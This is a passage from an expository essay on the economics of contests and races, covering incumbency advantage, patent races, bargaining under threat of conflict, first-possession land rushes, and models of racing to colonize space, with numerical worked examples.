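With G = 100, q = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the value of winning, W, is about 278, and each side spends 25 a year, or 50 in total. If one group held the cost advantage permanently, winning would be worth only the rent of 100, and each side would spend 9. Becoming the incumbent is worth more when the incumbent's position is stronger, so the challenger has a reason to keep fighting even though it will probably lose. Mehlum and Moene cite Angola, where UNITA rebels fought an overwhelmingly stronger government between 1975 and 2000.

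The challenger's effort does little to improve its position. Both sides spend 25, but the incumbent's money buys nine times as much fighting capacity as the challenger's. All future rents have a present value of 500, of which the incumbent can expect 236 and the challenger 14. Fighting uses up the remaining 250, half of the total. Mehlum and Moene conclude that the paradox of power is not a general rule.

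An even larger edge eventually reduces the fighting. At d = 0.8, the groups waste 50 percent of the rent when they are equally strong, 62.5 percent when the incumbent has a 75 percent chance of holding on, 50 percent again when it has a 90 percent chance, and 9 percent when it has a 99 percent chance. A later paper, *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* (Mehlum and Moene, 2016), describes two opposing effects. A greater edge makes winning power more valuable but also more difficult. The first effect is stronger when the edge is moderate, but the second dominates when the edge is very large, and the challenger then "essentially gives up".

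When foreign governments try to calm a conflict by helping whoever is in power, they increase that side's edge. These results imply that this gives the rebels more to fight for if they expect to inherit it.

In the 2005 model, the advantage comes from holding power and is the same for both groups. This explains why a lead persists, but the lead need not be permanent. Regimes last ten years on average, and over a very long period each group can expect to rule half of the time. In the 2016 paper, one group can make better use of office than the other. Its example is Chile, where Salvador Allende and Augusto Pinochet both held power but only Pinochet had the army's support.

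An early lead can have more lasting effects when there are three or more rivals. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) treats power as something parties accumulate over time that helps them win conflicts over resources. The faster a party builds power, the more each addition costs. When the parties are closely matched, they have similar, strong reasons to build, and the rising cost keeps any of them from running ahead. But when one is far ahead, the others have little reason to build, and the rising cost keeps them from catching up. Papazyan (2026) finds that in large societies with unchecked political competition, power and resources generally end up with a few parties. The result depends on the difference form as well as on rising costs, so it is subject to the same doubt about whether k stays the same as the parties grow.

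### Falling behind in a patent race

In Mehlum and Moene's model, the contest is repeated indefinitely. A patent race ends when someone wins, and a party that is behind may decide that continuing is pointless. Christopher Harris and John Vickers developed the best-known models of such races in the 1980s. In their 1985 model, two firms advance towards a finishing line with no uncertainty about their progress. Once one firm is far enough ahead, the other stops, and the leader can finish at its own pace. In a 1987 model, progress is uncertain and the follower may continue, but the leader tries harder. Both try hardest when they are close together.

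A race of up to three rounds shows how this *discouragement* works. Suppose two equal firms compete for a patent worth 100, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs. In each round, a firm's chance of making the breakthrough follows the lottery rule.

If both firms have one breakthrough, the next one decides the race. This is an ordinary contest for 100, in which each firm spends 25 and expects to gain 25. Suppose instead that one firm leads by one to nil. If the leader wins this round, it gets 100, and if it loses, it still expects 25 from the deciding round, so its stake is 75. The follower gets nothing if it loses and only draws level if it wins, which is worth 25, so its stake is 25. The leader therefore has three times as much at stake as the follower, although the patent is worth the same to both firms.

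The leader spends about 14 in this round and the follower about 5, which gives the leader a 75 percent chance of winning the race immediately. Its overall chance of getting the patent, including through a deciding round, is 87.5 percent. The two firms are identical and each spent about 16 at the start, when they were level, but a single lucky breakthrough makes one a strong favourite and discourages the other from spending.

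The follower is worse off when each round is more decisive. At m = 2, the firms' combined spending in an even deciding round equals the whole prize, so each expects to gain nothing. Drawing level is therefore worthless, and the follower gives up as soon as it falls behind. All the serious spending is in the first round, where each firm spends 50.

A trailing firm is less discouraged if it can overtake its rival in one step, for example with a discovery that makes the rival's earlier work obsolete. It is also less discouraged if second place has some value, or if it does not know how far behind it is.

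### Which side each condition favours

The table lists the kind of advantage that matters in each case, because the richer side does not always have the most at stake or lead the race.

| Condition | Side it favours |
|---|---|
| Outside prize small enough for both sides to contest fully | Neither, since they get equal shares |
| Very large outside prize, m below 1 | The richer side gets more, but its lead narrows |
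| Very large outside prize, m = 1 | The richer side keeps its lead in proportion |
| Very large outside prize, m above 1 | The richer side widens its lead |
| Common pool, low or moderate decisiveness | The poorer side |
| Common pool, very high decisiveness | The richer side |
| Complementary production | The richer side, compared with additive production |
| Risk aversion, with some wealth outside the contest | The richer side |
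| Unequal skill at fighting | The more skilled side |
| Difference form, very unequal stakes | The side with more at stake, while the other may submit |
| Difference form, both efforts growing in proportion | The side with the larger effort |
| Edge that passes to the winner | The current incumbent |
| Race in several stages | The leader, especially if each stage is decisive |

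## Why expecting a peaceful division does not stop the build-up

Parties who expect to settle still have reason to spend on strength, because strength raises a party's threat point and with it the share it can demand. Garfinkel and Skaperdas call this settlement "in the shadow of conflict". Their model shows how much effort remains when both sides know they will reach a deal.

### Arming first and bargaining later

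The game has two stages. In the first, each party divides its resources between effort and production, as the two valleys did. In the second, the parties know each other's efforts and negotiate over their combined output. If they agree on a division, they carry it out. If either refuses, they fight, and the winner takes the fraction f of the output that survives.

Because a fight would destroy part of the output, the parties settle, and how much they spend beforehand depends on the division they expect.

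Suppose the two sides have average resources of 100, m = 1, and a fight would destroy half of the output, so f = 0.5. If they expect to fight, each spends 50, the same as if fighting destroyed nothing, because destruction halves both what a side gains from a better chance of winning and what it loses by producing less. The two sides produce 100, the fight leaves 50, and each expects 25.

Suppose the two sides expect to settle and divide the output in proportion to their chances of winning. The gains and losses from an extra unit of effort are in the same proportion as before, so each side again spends 50 on arms. The settlement saves the output that a fight would have destroyed, and each side gets 50, but it does not reduce spending on arms.

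Another possible rule is to *split the surplus*. Each side gets its threat point plus half of what the two gain by not fighting. That gain is a fraction 1 - f of the output, so the share of party 1 is

f · p1 + (1 - f)/2

With f = 0.5, a side that made two thirds of the total effort gets 58 percent of the output instead of 67 percent. Extra effort now raises a party's share by only f times as much as it raises its chance of winning. With Q for the output and R for the average resources, the best effort for each side is x = f · m · Q/2. Since Q = 2(R - x), this gives

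x = f · m · R / (f · m + 1)

which is 33 in the example.

| What the parties expect | Effort of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| A fight | 50 | 25 |
| A division by winning chances | 50 | 50 |
| An equal split of the gain from settling | 33 | 67 |
| No arming by either side | 0 | 100 |

The same formula covers any rule that combines winning chances and an even split, with the weight on winning chances in place of f. The parties arm more when the division follows the threat point more closely. A weight of 0.1 gives an effort of 9, a weight of 0.5 gives 33, and a weight of 1 gives 50.

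With a fixed prize, expecting peace can even increase arming. Suppose two countries contest a seabed worth 100, and a fight would destroy half of its value. If they expect to fight, each spends 12.5, because the winner will get only 50. If they expect to divide the intact seabed in proportion to their chances of winning a fight, each spends 25. Each still nets 25, compared with 12.5 from fighting. If they instead split equally the 50 that a fight would destroy, and divide only the other 50 by their chances of winning, each spends 12.5 and nets 37.5.

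### Three rules of division

In this simple model, a unit of output is worth the same whichever side gets it, and several well-known bargaining rules give the same division. The rules give different divisions when each extra unit is worth less than the one before. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three rules for dividing contested land. The parties combine land with labour to produce food, and labour used for arms produces none.

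The rules use two reference points, the threat point and each side's *ideal payoff*, which is the most it could get if its rival accepted no more than a threat-point payoff. Splitting the surplus gives both sides the same gain over their threat points. The *equal sacrifice* rule makes both sides give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule, proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

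For example, suppose there are 100 units of land, a country's harvest is 10 times the square root of its land, and one country has a 75 percent chance of winning a war for all of it. The war would give the two countries expected harvests of 75 and 25. Their ideal payoffs are about 97 and 66.

| Rule | Land for the stronger country | Harvests, stronger and weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 83 | 91 and 41 |
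| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 76 | 87 and 48 |
| Equal sacrifice | 71 | 84 and 54 |

If the two countries were equally strong, every rule would give each of them 50 units of land. A country that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent therefore gains 33 units under the first rule but only 21 under the last.

Anbarci and colleagues proved that two identical parties arm the most if they expect to split the surplus, less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and least under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half of the land in every case, so the extra arming is wasted, and both parties are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off when they split the surplus. Under equal sacrifice, arming takes away labour and so lowers a party's own ideal payoff, which counts against it in the division, and arming helps only by lowering the rival's ideal payoff.

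The ranking can fail if the parties are very different, because a rule that reduces spending on arms may also give one of them a worse share. In numerical experiments, this happened only when the differences were substantial. Neither splitting the surplus nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever the best of the three for both parties.

Anbarci and colleagues use these results to interpret diplomats' habit of condemning threats while their own countries stay armed. Such talk looks hypocritical, but it lowers the return on arming if it sustains a norm that threats should count for little in negotiations. In the model, the parties follow the rule by assumption. A real country with a 75 percent chance of winning could refuse 71 units of land and hold out for 83, so the norm helps only if such a country accepts the smaller amount.

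*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends this comparison to countries that trade with each other. It finds that if the gains from trade are large enough, either equal sacrifice or splitting the surplus can support peace without arming. The Nash bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their threat points, always leads to some arming. If the gains from trade are small, the countries arm under every rule.

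### When fighting would be more destructive

If the parties split the surplus, they arm less when war would be more destructive. With average resources of 100 and m = 1, each side spends 47 on arms if a fight would destroy a tenth of the output, and only 9 if it would destroy nine tenths. This result assumes that a fight destroys a fixed fraction of output, however many weapons there are.

In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo assume that damage grows with the parties' arming, and find that parties arm more to protect a settlement than to fight. Suppose that a side that spends x on weapons destroys 0.01 · x² units of output if it fights. If both sides plan to fight, each spends 33, because more weapons would destroy more of what it hopes to win. They produce 133, the fight destroys 22, and each expects 56. If they instead plan to divide the output in proportion to their chances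 of winning, the weapons destroy nothing, so the sides have less reason to limit their spending. Each then spends 50 and gets 50, which is less than the 56 each would expect from fighting.

The result holds only if the parties choose between fighting and bargaining when they choose their efforts. Once each has spent only 33, they could cancel the fight, save the 22 and take 67 each. They would do that in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-stage game, and if they foresaw it, they would arm for a settlement from the start.

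Laboratory evidence suggests that people fight less when the damage from fighting depends on how heavily they are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* reports an experiment in which pairs repeatedly chose between splitting a resource and fighting over it. According to Chang and Luo's summary, fights were least common when weapons were cheap and the damage grew with their number, and most common when weapons were cheap and the damage did not depend on them.

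A costlier war can also encourage one side to challenge the other. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) presents a model in which a country can make a claim that it cannot withdraw, and its rival must then concede or fight. Suppose each holds half of a territory worth 100 and the challenger would win a war 60 percent of the time. If a war costs each side 10, the rival expects a net 30 from fighting, so it will concede up to 70. If a war costs each side 30, it will concede up to 90. Higher costs therefore make a challenge more profitable, until the rival would rather concede everything than fight. Beyond that point, higher costs only make countries more cautious, because both may challenge at once and end up at war.

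### Fighting now to avoid arming later

Economists often explain wars by hidden information. Each side knows its own strength best and gains by exaggerating it, so neither can trust what the other says. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) showed that rational parties may fight even if they know everything about each other, because settling today means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage over the rival.

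Suppose that the seabed yields V = 100 in each of two periods and that the two countries are equally strong. They arm at the start of a period and then either settle or fight. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the yield of both periods and never has to arm again, because the loser is permanently out of the contest. The fight reduces the yield in each period to a fraction f of V. Let d be the present value of one unit received in the next period.

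When the countries decide whether to fight, they have already paid for their first-period arms, so that cost does not affect the choice. By fighting, each expects

f · V · (1 + d) / 2

By settling, each gets V/2 now. In the second period they must arm again. If they split the surplus, each spends f · m · V/4, so settling is worth

V/2 + d · (V/2 - f · m · V/4)

Fighting is better for both if

f > (1 + d) / (1 + d + d · m/2)

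With m = 1 and no discounting (d = 1), the right-hand side is 2/2.5, or 0.8. Both countries therefore prefer war if it destroys less than 20 percent of the seabed's yield.

If war destroys 10 percent, for example, each country expects 90 from fighting and 77.5 from settling. Fighting destroys 20 of their combined yield but saves the 45 they would otherwise spend on arms in the second period. If war destroys 30 percent, each expects 70 from fighting and 82.5 from settling, so they settle. Each would get 100 if both could commit not to arm in the second period. They can agree to divide the current yield, but they cannot make an enforceable contract on future arms, so they fight when war destroys only 10 percent.

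A more valuable future makes war more attractive. At d = 0.5, war is worthwhile only if it destroys less than about 14 percent. With no discounting and a second yield ten times the first, the limit rises to 31 percent, and it approaches a third as the future yield grows further. More decisive contests also favour war, because a settled peace then requires more arming.

These numbers hold only if the war ends the rivalry. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the loser need not disappear, as long as it ends up much weaker than the winner. But if the loser can recover quickly, or another rival takes its place, the winner must keep arming and gains much less from the war.

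### Two effects of caring about the future

An older argument, from the theory of repeated games, holds that concern for the future promotes peace. Many social scientists took up this theory after Robert Axelrod's work of 1984. Suppose the seabed yields 100 every year, and two countries agree to stay unarmed and take 50 each. A country that secretly arms can take almost all 100 this year. From next year on, both countries arm as they would without an agreement, and each nets 25.

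Keeping the agreement is worth 50/(1 - d), counting all future years. Cheating is worth 100 + 25d/(1 - d). Keeping it is at least as good if d is at least two thirds, so countries that are patient enough can stay unarmed without a court.

But this assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate the next year. If the cheater can take the seabed permanently, cheating is worth f · 100/(1 - d), where f is the fraction of the yield that survives. Greater patience raises this value and the value of the agreement in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect whether countries cheat. The agreement holds only if taking the seabed would destroy at least half of its yield.

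Concern for the future supports restraint if the rivals will meet again on similar terms, but weakens it if winning now would also decide later contests. Uncertainty about future resources can also weaken restraint. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite Garfinkel's 1990 finding that self-interested parties will keep to a narrower range of peaceful arrangements when resources are more variable, and a wider range when average resources are higher.

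McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the pessimistic version in the laboratory. Participants could not make contracts about arms, and fighting changed their future positions in a way that settling did not. They chose destructive conflict more often as the future became more important, as the model predicts. The experiment supports the reasoning about incentives, but it doesn't measure how often real victories last long enough for that reasoning to apply.

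### Settling by a coin flip

In these models, the parties negotiate after they have armed. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, instead let people settle before spending anything. In their experiment, pairs competed for a prize of 100 under the lottery rule, but each unit of the stronger player's effort counted for either 4 or 1.5 times as much as the weaker player's. Before the contest, both could agree to award the prize by a fair coin flip, and the computer enforced the result. If either refused, they had to compete.

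The coin flip is worth 50 to each player. At a strength ratio of 4 to 1, the contest is worth 64 to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker, so the stronger one should refuse the coin flip. At 1.5 to 1, the contest is worth 36 to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker, so both should accept. In theory, the stronger player should accept if it is no more than about 2.4 times as strong as the weaker one.

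| Strength ratio | Predicted frequency of conflict | Observed frequency of conflict | Part of the prize saved, without and with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 100% | 63% | 55 and 76 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 0% | 40% | 45 and 76 |

Conflict was less common between more equal players, as the theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. By preventing contests, the coin option increased the amount of the prize left after subtracting effort by 39 percent for the unequal pairs and 69 percent for the more equal ones. Players who did compete spent about as much as players who never had the option.

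Some of the gap between theory and behaviour was unavoidable, because mistakes can only move an average away from a prediction of 0 or 100 percent. The stronger players also had less at stake, since they lost an average of 14 by making the wrong decision. The weaker players lost 46 or 34 when a contest replaced the coin flip, and they rarely chose to fight.

Some players may also care about doing better than their rivals. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) uses theory to study which decision rules survive when players in a small population succeed or fail by their relative payoffs. A player may then start a fight that harms both sides because it harms the rival more. Suppose two players' strengths are in the ratio 60 to 40. If each cares only about its own payoff, both will accept any peaceful division that gives the stronger one between 36 and 84 percent. Under the surviving rule,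 the stronger player accepts no less than 60 percent and the weaker no less than 40, so 60 to 40 is the only peaceful division possible.

This could explain why the stronger players at 1.5 to 1 rejected the coin a third of the time. It does not explain why the stronger players at 4 to 1 accepted it 40 percent of the time, even though competing would have given them more money on average and a larger lead. It seems more likely that they thought an even chance was fair or wanted to avoid the contest.

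A fair coin is also a poor settlement for very unequal players. At 4 to 1, self-interest would lead both to accept a coin that gave the stronger player an 80 percent chance, since the stronger would expect 80 instead of 64 and the weaker 20 instead of 4. Yet negotiating the terms may not remove the difficulty entirely. In an experiment on bargaining before a contest, Herbst, Konrad and Morath found that outcomes were most efficient when power was balanced, and that how much a mediator's proposals mattered depended on the balance of power.

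### What an agreement must fix

An agreement can fix the parties' shares, their efforts or both. If a court could enforce fixed shares, the agreement would not need to limit effort, because more patrol boats would not bring a country more seabed. Without a court, a strong enough party can reopen the division. Suppose two countries have agreed to split the seabed equally, and a fight would leave the winner 80 percent of its value. A country then does better by fighting if its chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent. The agreement can survive a moderate imbalance in strength, but the countries still have to watch each other's efforts.

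Arms-control treaties limit effort, as do proposed agreements to slow AI development. Under the lottery rule, two countries that contest a seabed worth 100 spend 25 each without a limit. A limit of 20 each raises their net payoffs from 25 to 30, and a country can gain at most about 0.6 by cheating. A limit of 5 each raises their net payoffs to 45, but a country that secretly spends 17 can expect a net payoff of about 60. Lower limits save more but make cheating more tempting, so they need better monitoring. A limit on patrol boats may also lead the countries to spend on submarines instead, and it does not settle who will get the seabed.

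Timing matters because a party that already knows it is strong has less reason to share equally. In the coin-flip experiment's contest at 4 to 1, the stronger side expects 64 and the weaker 4. If two parties each have an even chance of becoming the stronger one, each expects 34 on average from the contest, and both gain from a binding promise to share the 100 equally. Once they know which is stronger, that side will refuse. A party should accept the equal split in advance even if it thinks it will probably be the stronger one, unless it is more than about 77 percent sure.

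Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider a similar promise within groups. If members could commit in advance to a rule for sharing whatever their group won, larger groups would mean less conflict, and a single group containing everyone would be best. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas do not assume that members can make such commitments, since the members of a winning group may fight one another over the prize.

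An early promise to share is attractive because it would bind whichever party later turns out to be stronger. It is hard to enforce because that party would then have the most to gain from breaking it and the best means of doing so. The parties can keep some arms to defend the agreement, but this uses up part of what they hoped to save. They can also threaten to rearm if anyone cheats, but this deters cheating only if they would notice it and could respond before the cheater had won.

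## Races to claim resources that nobody yet owns

The two seabed countries waste resources when they build boats to hold each other off, and they can also waste them by drilling too early. If a resource goes to whoever occupies it first, rivals compete by arriving before it is worth occupying. They can lose its whole net value without any fighting.

Lawyers call this rule *first possession*. It has governed frontier farms, wild fish and patents. In 1968, Yoram Barzel analysed the timing of inventions under such a rule, and *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock 1986) applied his reasoning to land and other resources.

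### Claiming thirty years too soon

Suppose opening up a stretch of seabed has a one-time cost of 100. The yearly return is small at first but grows by 3 percent a year as demand rises, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

A sole owner would wait to start until the return reaches 5 a year, because each year of delay saves 5 in interest on the 100 cost but forgoes that year's return. A return of y that grows at 3 percent forever has a present value of y / (0.05 - 0.03), or 50y. At a return of 5, the seabed is worth 250, or 150 after the cost.

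If nobody owns the seabed, anyone who waits that long will lose it to a rival. When the return is 4, the seabed is worth 200 and claiming it costs 100, so someone will already have claimed it. The same is true at a return of 3. Each rival gains by claiming slightly earlier than the others, which pushes the claim back to when the return is only 2 and the seabed is worth exactly the 100 it costs to claim. The return takes about 30 years to grow from 2 to 5, so the racers claim the seabed about 30 years too soon.

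The owner's 150, discounted over those 30 years, is worth about 33 on the day the racers claim. The racers end up with nothing on net, because for 30 years their 100 earns less than the 5 a year it could have earned elsewhere, and this shortfall cancels the later gain.

Suppose the annual return from a resource grows at a rate g, which is below the discount rate r, and claiming the resource costs C. An owner starts when the return reaches r · C, while racers start when it reaches (r - g) · C. Faster growth makes the race worse because the racers start even earlier relative to the owner. With a 5 percent discount rate, a cost of 100 and 4 percent growth, the racers claim the resource when the return is 1 rather than 5, about 40 years early.

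Only the winner of the race spends the 100, as in an ordinary auction, whereas in Tullock's contest the losers spend too. The rivals in effect bid by moving earlier instead of offering more money. A seller could use the money, but nobody benefits from the wasted years. Two equal rivals are enough to destroy the whole net value, whereas under the lottery rule they would dissipate only half of the prize.

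In *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, Lueck (1995) showed that a race between parties with different costs destroys only part of the value. Suppose one party can open the seabed for 80 and its rival needs 100. The low-cost party has to move just before its rival would, at a return of 2. The claim is then worth 100, so the party keeps 20, about half of what it could have gained by waiting for the best time. If its cost were 50, it would keep nearly all of its potential gain.

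### Auctions and limited titles

Haddock considers several ways to stop the race. A government can take title first and then auction it. In the example, bidders would pay up to 33 on the day racers would otherwise have claimed the seabed, and the winner would leave it untouched for 30 years. The United States has done roughly this with minerals on its continental shelf. A tax that rises with the return would also remove the reason to hurry, but officials would have to separate the growth in the resource's value from the results of the holder's own work.

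Another option is to limit how long a claim lasts. If a claimant could keep the seabed for only about 25 years, the returns would not cover the cost until they reached 5 a year, so even racers would start at the right time. Patents expire for a similar reason.

An auction requires someone to define in advance what is for sale, so nobody in the 1700s could have auctioned rights to the radio spectrum. Under first possession, the hope of a claim gives people a reason to search for resources that are still unknown. The Moon is already known, so Haddock considers first possession a particularly wasteful rule for it.

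An auction also needs a seller whose title others respect. Haddock points out that first possession depends on force, and contrasts it with *mightiest possession*, under which the strongest party takes the land. American Indians occupied the interior of the continent first, but they lacked the power to make the law recognize their title. If governments can gain by taking title to a new resource, they will compete to take it, and because no authority stands above them, the race to be first becomes a contest of strength again.

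### The Oklahoma land rushes

At noon on 22 April 1889, the US government opened about two million acres of what is now Oklahoma to settlers. Tens of thousands of people waited at the boundary and then raced in by horse, wagon and train to stake a plot. Others, who became known as Sooners, had sneaked in beforehand.

*Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* tests a model based on Barzel's work, using the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims from five land rushes and one lottery. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, which is consistent with competition using up some of the land's value.

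The government had fixed the opening date, so settlers could not compete by farming years too early and competed on speed instead. A lottery removes the reason to hurry, because a fast horse does not improve anyone's odds. The data show that effort rose with the value of the prize, but not that settlers lost all of that value. Someone with an unusually fast horse could keep part of the gain, just as the party that can open the seabed cheaply can.

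Ordinary homesteads are closer to the seabed example. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could claim up to 160 acres free after living on the land and farming it for five years. They had to settle a plot before someone else did, even if farming it was not yet profitable. Terry Anderson and Peter Hill argued in 1990 that the rush to claim homesteads dissipated much of the land's value. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* finds that areas more exposed to homesteading have lower incomes and property values today. Both premature settlement and the small size of the plots could have contributed.

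### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) studied such a race for the stars in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, colonists send out *seeds*, which are craft that can build a colony from local materials, to *oases* such as stars. Each colony grows and then launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that no one has reached, because the leading seeds travel too fast for anyone behind to police them, so the first seed to land takes the oasis.

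Hanson assumes that the first colonists vary in what they want, that they act independently, and that their descendants tend to resemble them. He does not assume that they want to go as fast as possible. Suppose each colony's seeds started ten new colonies on average. A colony could then launch earlier, or build faster seeds of which fewer survive, and still replace itself. Colonists who did this would pull ahead, and after enough generations only they would be at the front. The process stops when each colony at the front starts just one other on average. The colonies then grow enormously but lose all of that growth in transit, much as rivals in a contest can dissipate the whole prize.

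Colonists at the front would also devote many resources to making their seeds sturdier. If one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the risk at every point along the way raises the survival rate to one in a million. A colony would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each sturdier seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists use up whatever they can quickly turn into seeds, and those who fall behind try to catch up instead of settling down. They leave behind anything that takes too long to exploit, which could include most of a star's light and mass. How much the race destroys therefore depends on how much of a star system can quickly be turned into seeds. Hanson wanted to know whether colonists could once have passed through our region and left it looking as empty as it does.

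Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. He argued that a strong central government could prevent the race, but only if it acted before independent colonists were too far away to threaten or reward.

### Objections to Hanson's model

In March 1998 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to know.

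Colonists with other goals could also copy the fast strategy and postpone everything else. For example, those who want to fill the universe with happy people could race as hard as anyone and start creating those people only once nothing was left to claim. The instructions to do so would add very little to a seed's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts anything much further away out of reach, so the gap could not grow much larger. The plan requires colonists to keep their original goals for billions of years, although error-correcting copies would make that easier for machines than for living things.

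In 2008 Hanson accepted a similar point, that selection works only weakly against a colony that leaves a few members behind, and that those few could later repopulate the burned-over region.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, questions how many generations colonization would take. If seeds travel only from star to star, crossing a galaxy takes many generations, which gives selection time to work. Sandberg instead considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies, which would take very few. He calculates that the mass of one solar system, used as fuel and material, could send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96 percent of the speed of light. Near the speed of light, dust and radiation limit how much faster a probe can safely go. He concludes that colonists would use only a very small part of the resources within reach to gain speed.

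Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years in one trip. The disagreement is therefore largely about engineering, and nobody yet knows how far a probe can travel and still work.

Sandberg's result also depends on whether extra probes help. Once all probes travel at the highest safe speed, a party can still send more of them, and each probe is then like a ticket in Tullock's lottery. Suppose two parties each hold half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Under the lottery rule, each party spends a quarter of a galaxy, or half of what it has. Sandberg agrees that racers at the speed limit could use up any amount of resources in this way.

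Below that limit, he finds that the richer of two groups takes everything, provided they start together and can see each other's plans. The richer group sends probes to the same places as its rival and uses its extra resources to make its probes faster. This is the limiting case in which the larger effort always wins.

The poorer group can win if its rival plans badly. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources, launches at once towards a target 200 light-years away, and arrives in 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years if it also launched at once. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. The richer group could have stayed ahead by settling nearby stars first too.

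Launching first can even be a mistake, because a later and faster probe may overtake an earlier one. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Those racing for very distant resources therefore have less reason to start early than Barzel's inventors or Haddock's farmers, at least while their technology is still improving. They may still use the resources too early once they arrive. Sandberg cites an argument that most of the resources' value lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too soon could reduce that value by a factor of 10^30.

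### How large and how distant the prize is

*If stars were given out today* calculates that if the stars in the reachable universe were divided in proportion to present wealth, each dollar would buy about 4.4 million of them. If only the Milky Way were divided, one star would cost about 4,500 dollars. In the simple contest model, two sides that both want a prize this large spend everything they have, so their present resources determine their shares.

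Discounting can make such a prize almost worthless. At 5 percent a year, anything that arrives in 1,000 years is worth about 1.5 × 10^21 times less today than on arrival. The reachable universe has about 2 × 10^21 stars, so all of them delivered in 1,000 years would be worth about as much as one star today. Most are at least millions of light-years away, so they would take far longer to arrive and be worth even less.

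The Sun's energy is much closer. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, estimates in its essay *How to Make the Future Better* that the resources of the solar system could increase usable energy about a billionfold. At a 5 percent annual discount rate, a gain of that size would have to be about 425 years away before the energy was worth no more than the present supply. If the energy became available in 50 years, it would still be worth nearly 90 million times the present supply.

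An impatient party therefore has a reason to compete for the solar system but not for other galaxies. A patient party wants both, but it has to compete nearby first because it needs nearby resources to build faster probes. Patience also makes early claims a worse problem. If the seabed racers discounted at 4 percent instead of 5, they would start about 46 years too soon.

For a party that does not discount the future at all, the risk that a rival will arrive first is a much stronger reason to hurry than the losses from delay itself. *Astronomical waste*, an essay about an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, repeats his estimate that each second of delay means the loss of more than 10^13 potential lives in our supercluster of galaxies alone. But this is a tiny fraction of the lives the supercluster could support over billions of years.

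### Whether a first claim can last

A race to be first makes sense only if the winner can keep what it claims. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with much less effort than an invasion would take. Sandberg assumes that nobody would invade, because the defenders could destroy the resources rather than surrender them.

If claims are less secure, rivals have less reason to claim early. Suppose the holder of the seabed has a 2 percent chance of losing it each year. Racers would wait until the return was 4 a year, only about seven years before the best time to claim. This delay saves nothing overall if the risk comes from rivals who spend heavily on weapons.

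The question is more immediate in the solar system, where one country might be able to keep the others out. Forethought's essay warns that a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by seizing unowned resources there. In a November 2026 podcast, summarized in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the United States could use this lead to lock rivals out, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. They also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break it but not use it.

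*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever first starts a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, will probably gain decisive control. One reader questioned whether space adds anything special, since on Earth, too, an economy that starts with more than half of all resources might keep increasing its share. If so, the race for the solar system may largely be decided before anyone builds much in space.

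The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they extract. In Lueck's terms, these companies own what they take from the stock but not the stock itself. They therefore have a reason to extract ore quickly, like the owners of neighbouring wells who drain the same oil field.

### Wanting all of it or only enough

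Some parties would have much more at stake than others. A party has *linear* values if a second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might have such values. A party that wants only safety and comfort for its own people would be satisfied with far less, perhaps a single star.

Suppose two parties, A and B, compete for 100 galaxies. Each galaxy is worth 1 to A. B values the first ten it gets at 1 each and the rest at nothing. Winning everything is therefore worth 100 to A and 10 to B. Under the lottery rule, each party's effort is proportional to its stake, so A exerts ten times as much effort as B.

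| Outcome | Effort of A and B | Net payoff of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all 100 galaxies | 8.3 and 0.8 | 82.6 and 0.1 |
| Each gets a share equal to its share of effort | 9 and 1 | 81 and 9 |
| They agree on 90 and 10 without a contest | 0 and 0 | 90 and 10 |

If the winner takes everything, B has only a 9 percent chance of winning. If each side instead gets a share that depends on its effort, B stops competing once it has the ten galaxies it wants. Both sides do best with an agreement, because B loses nothing by giving up the other 90.

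However, B's stake depends on what it gives up to compete. If B already has more than it wants today, it may give up almost nothing by using the surplus in a race.

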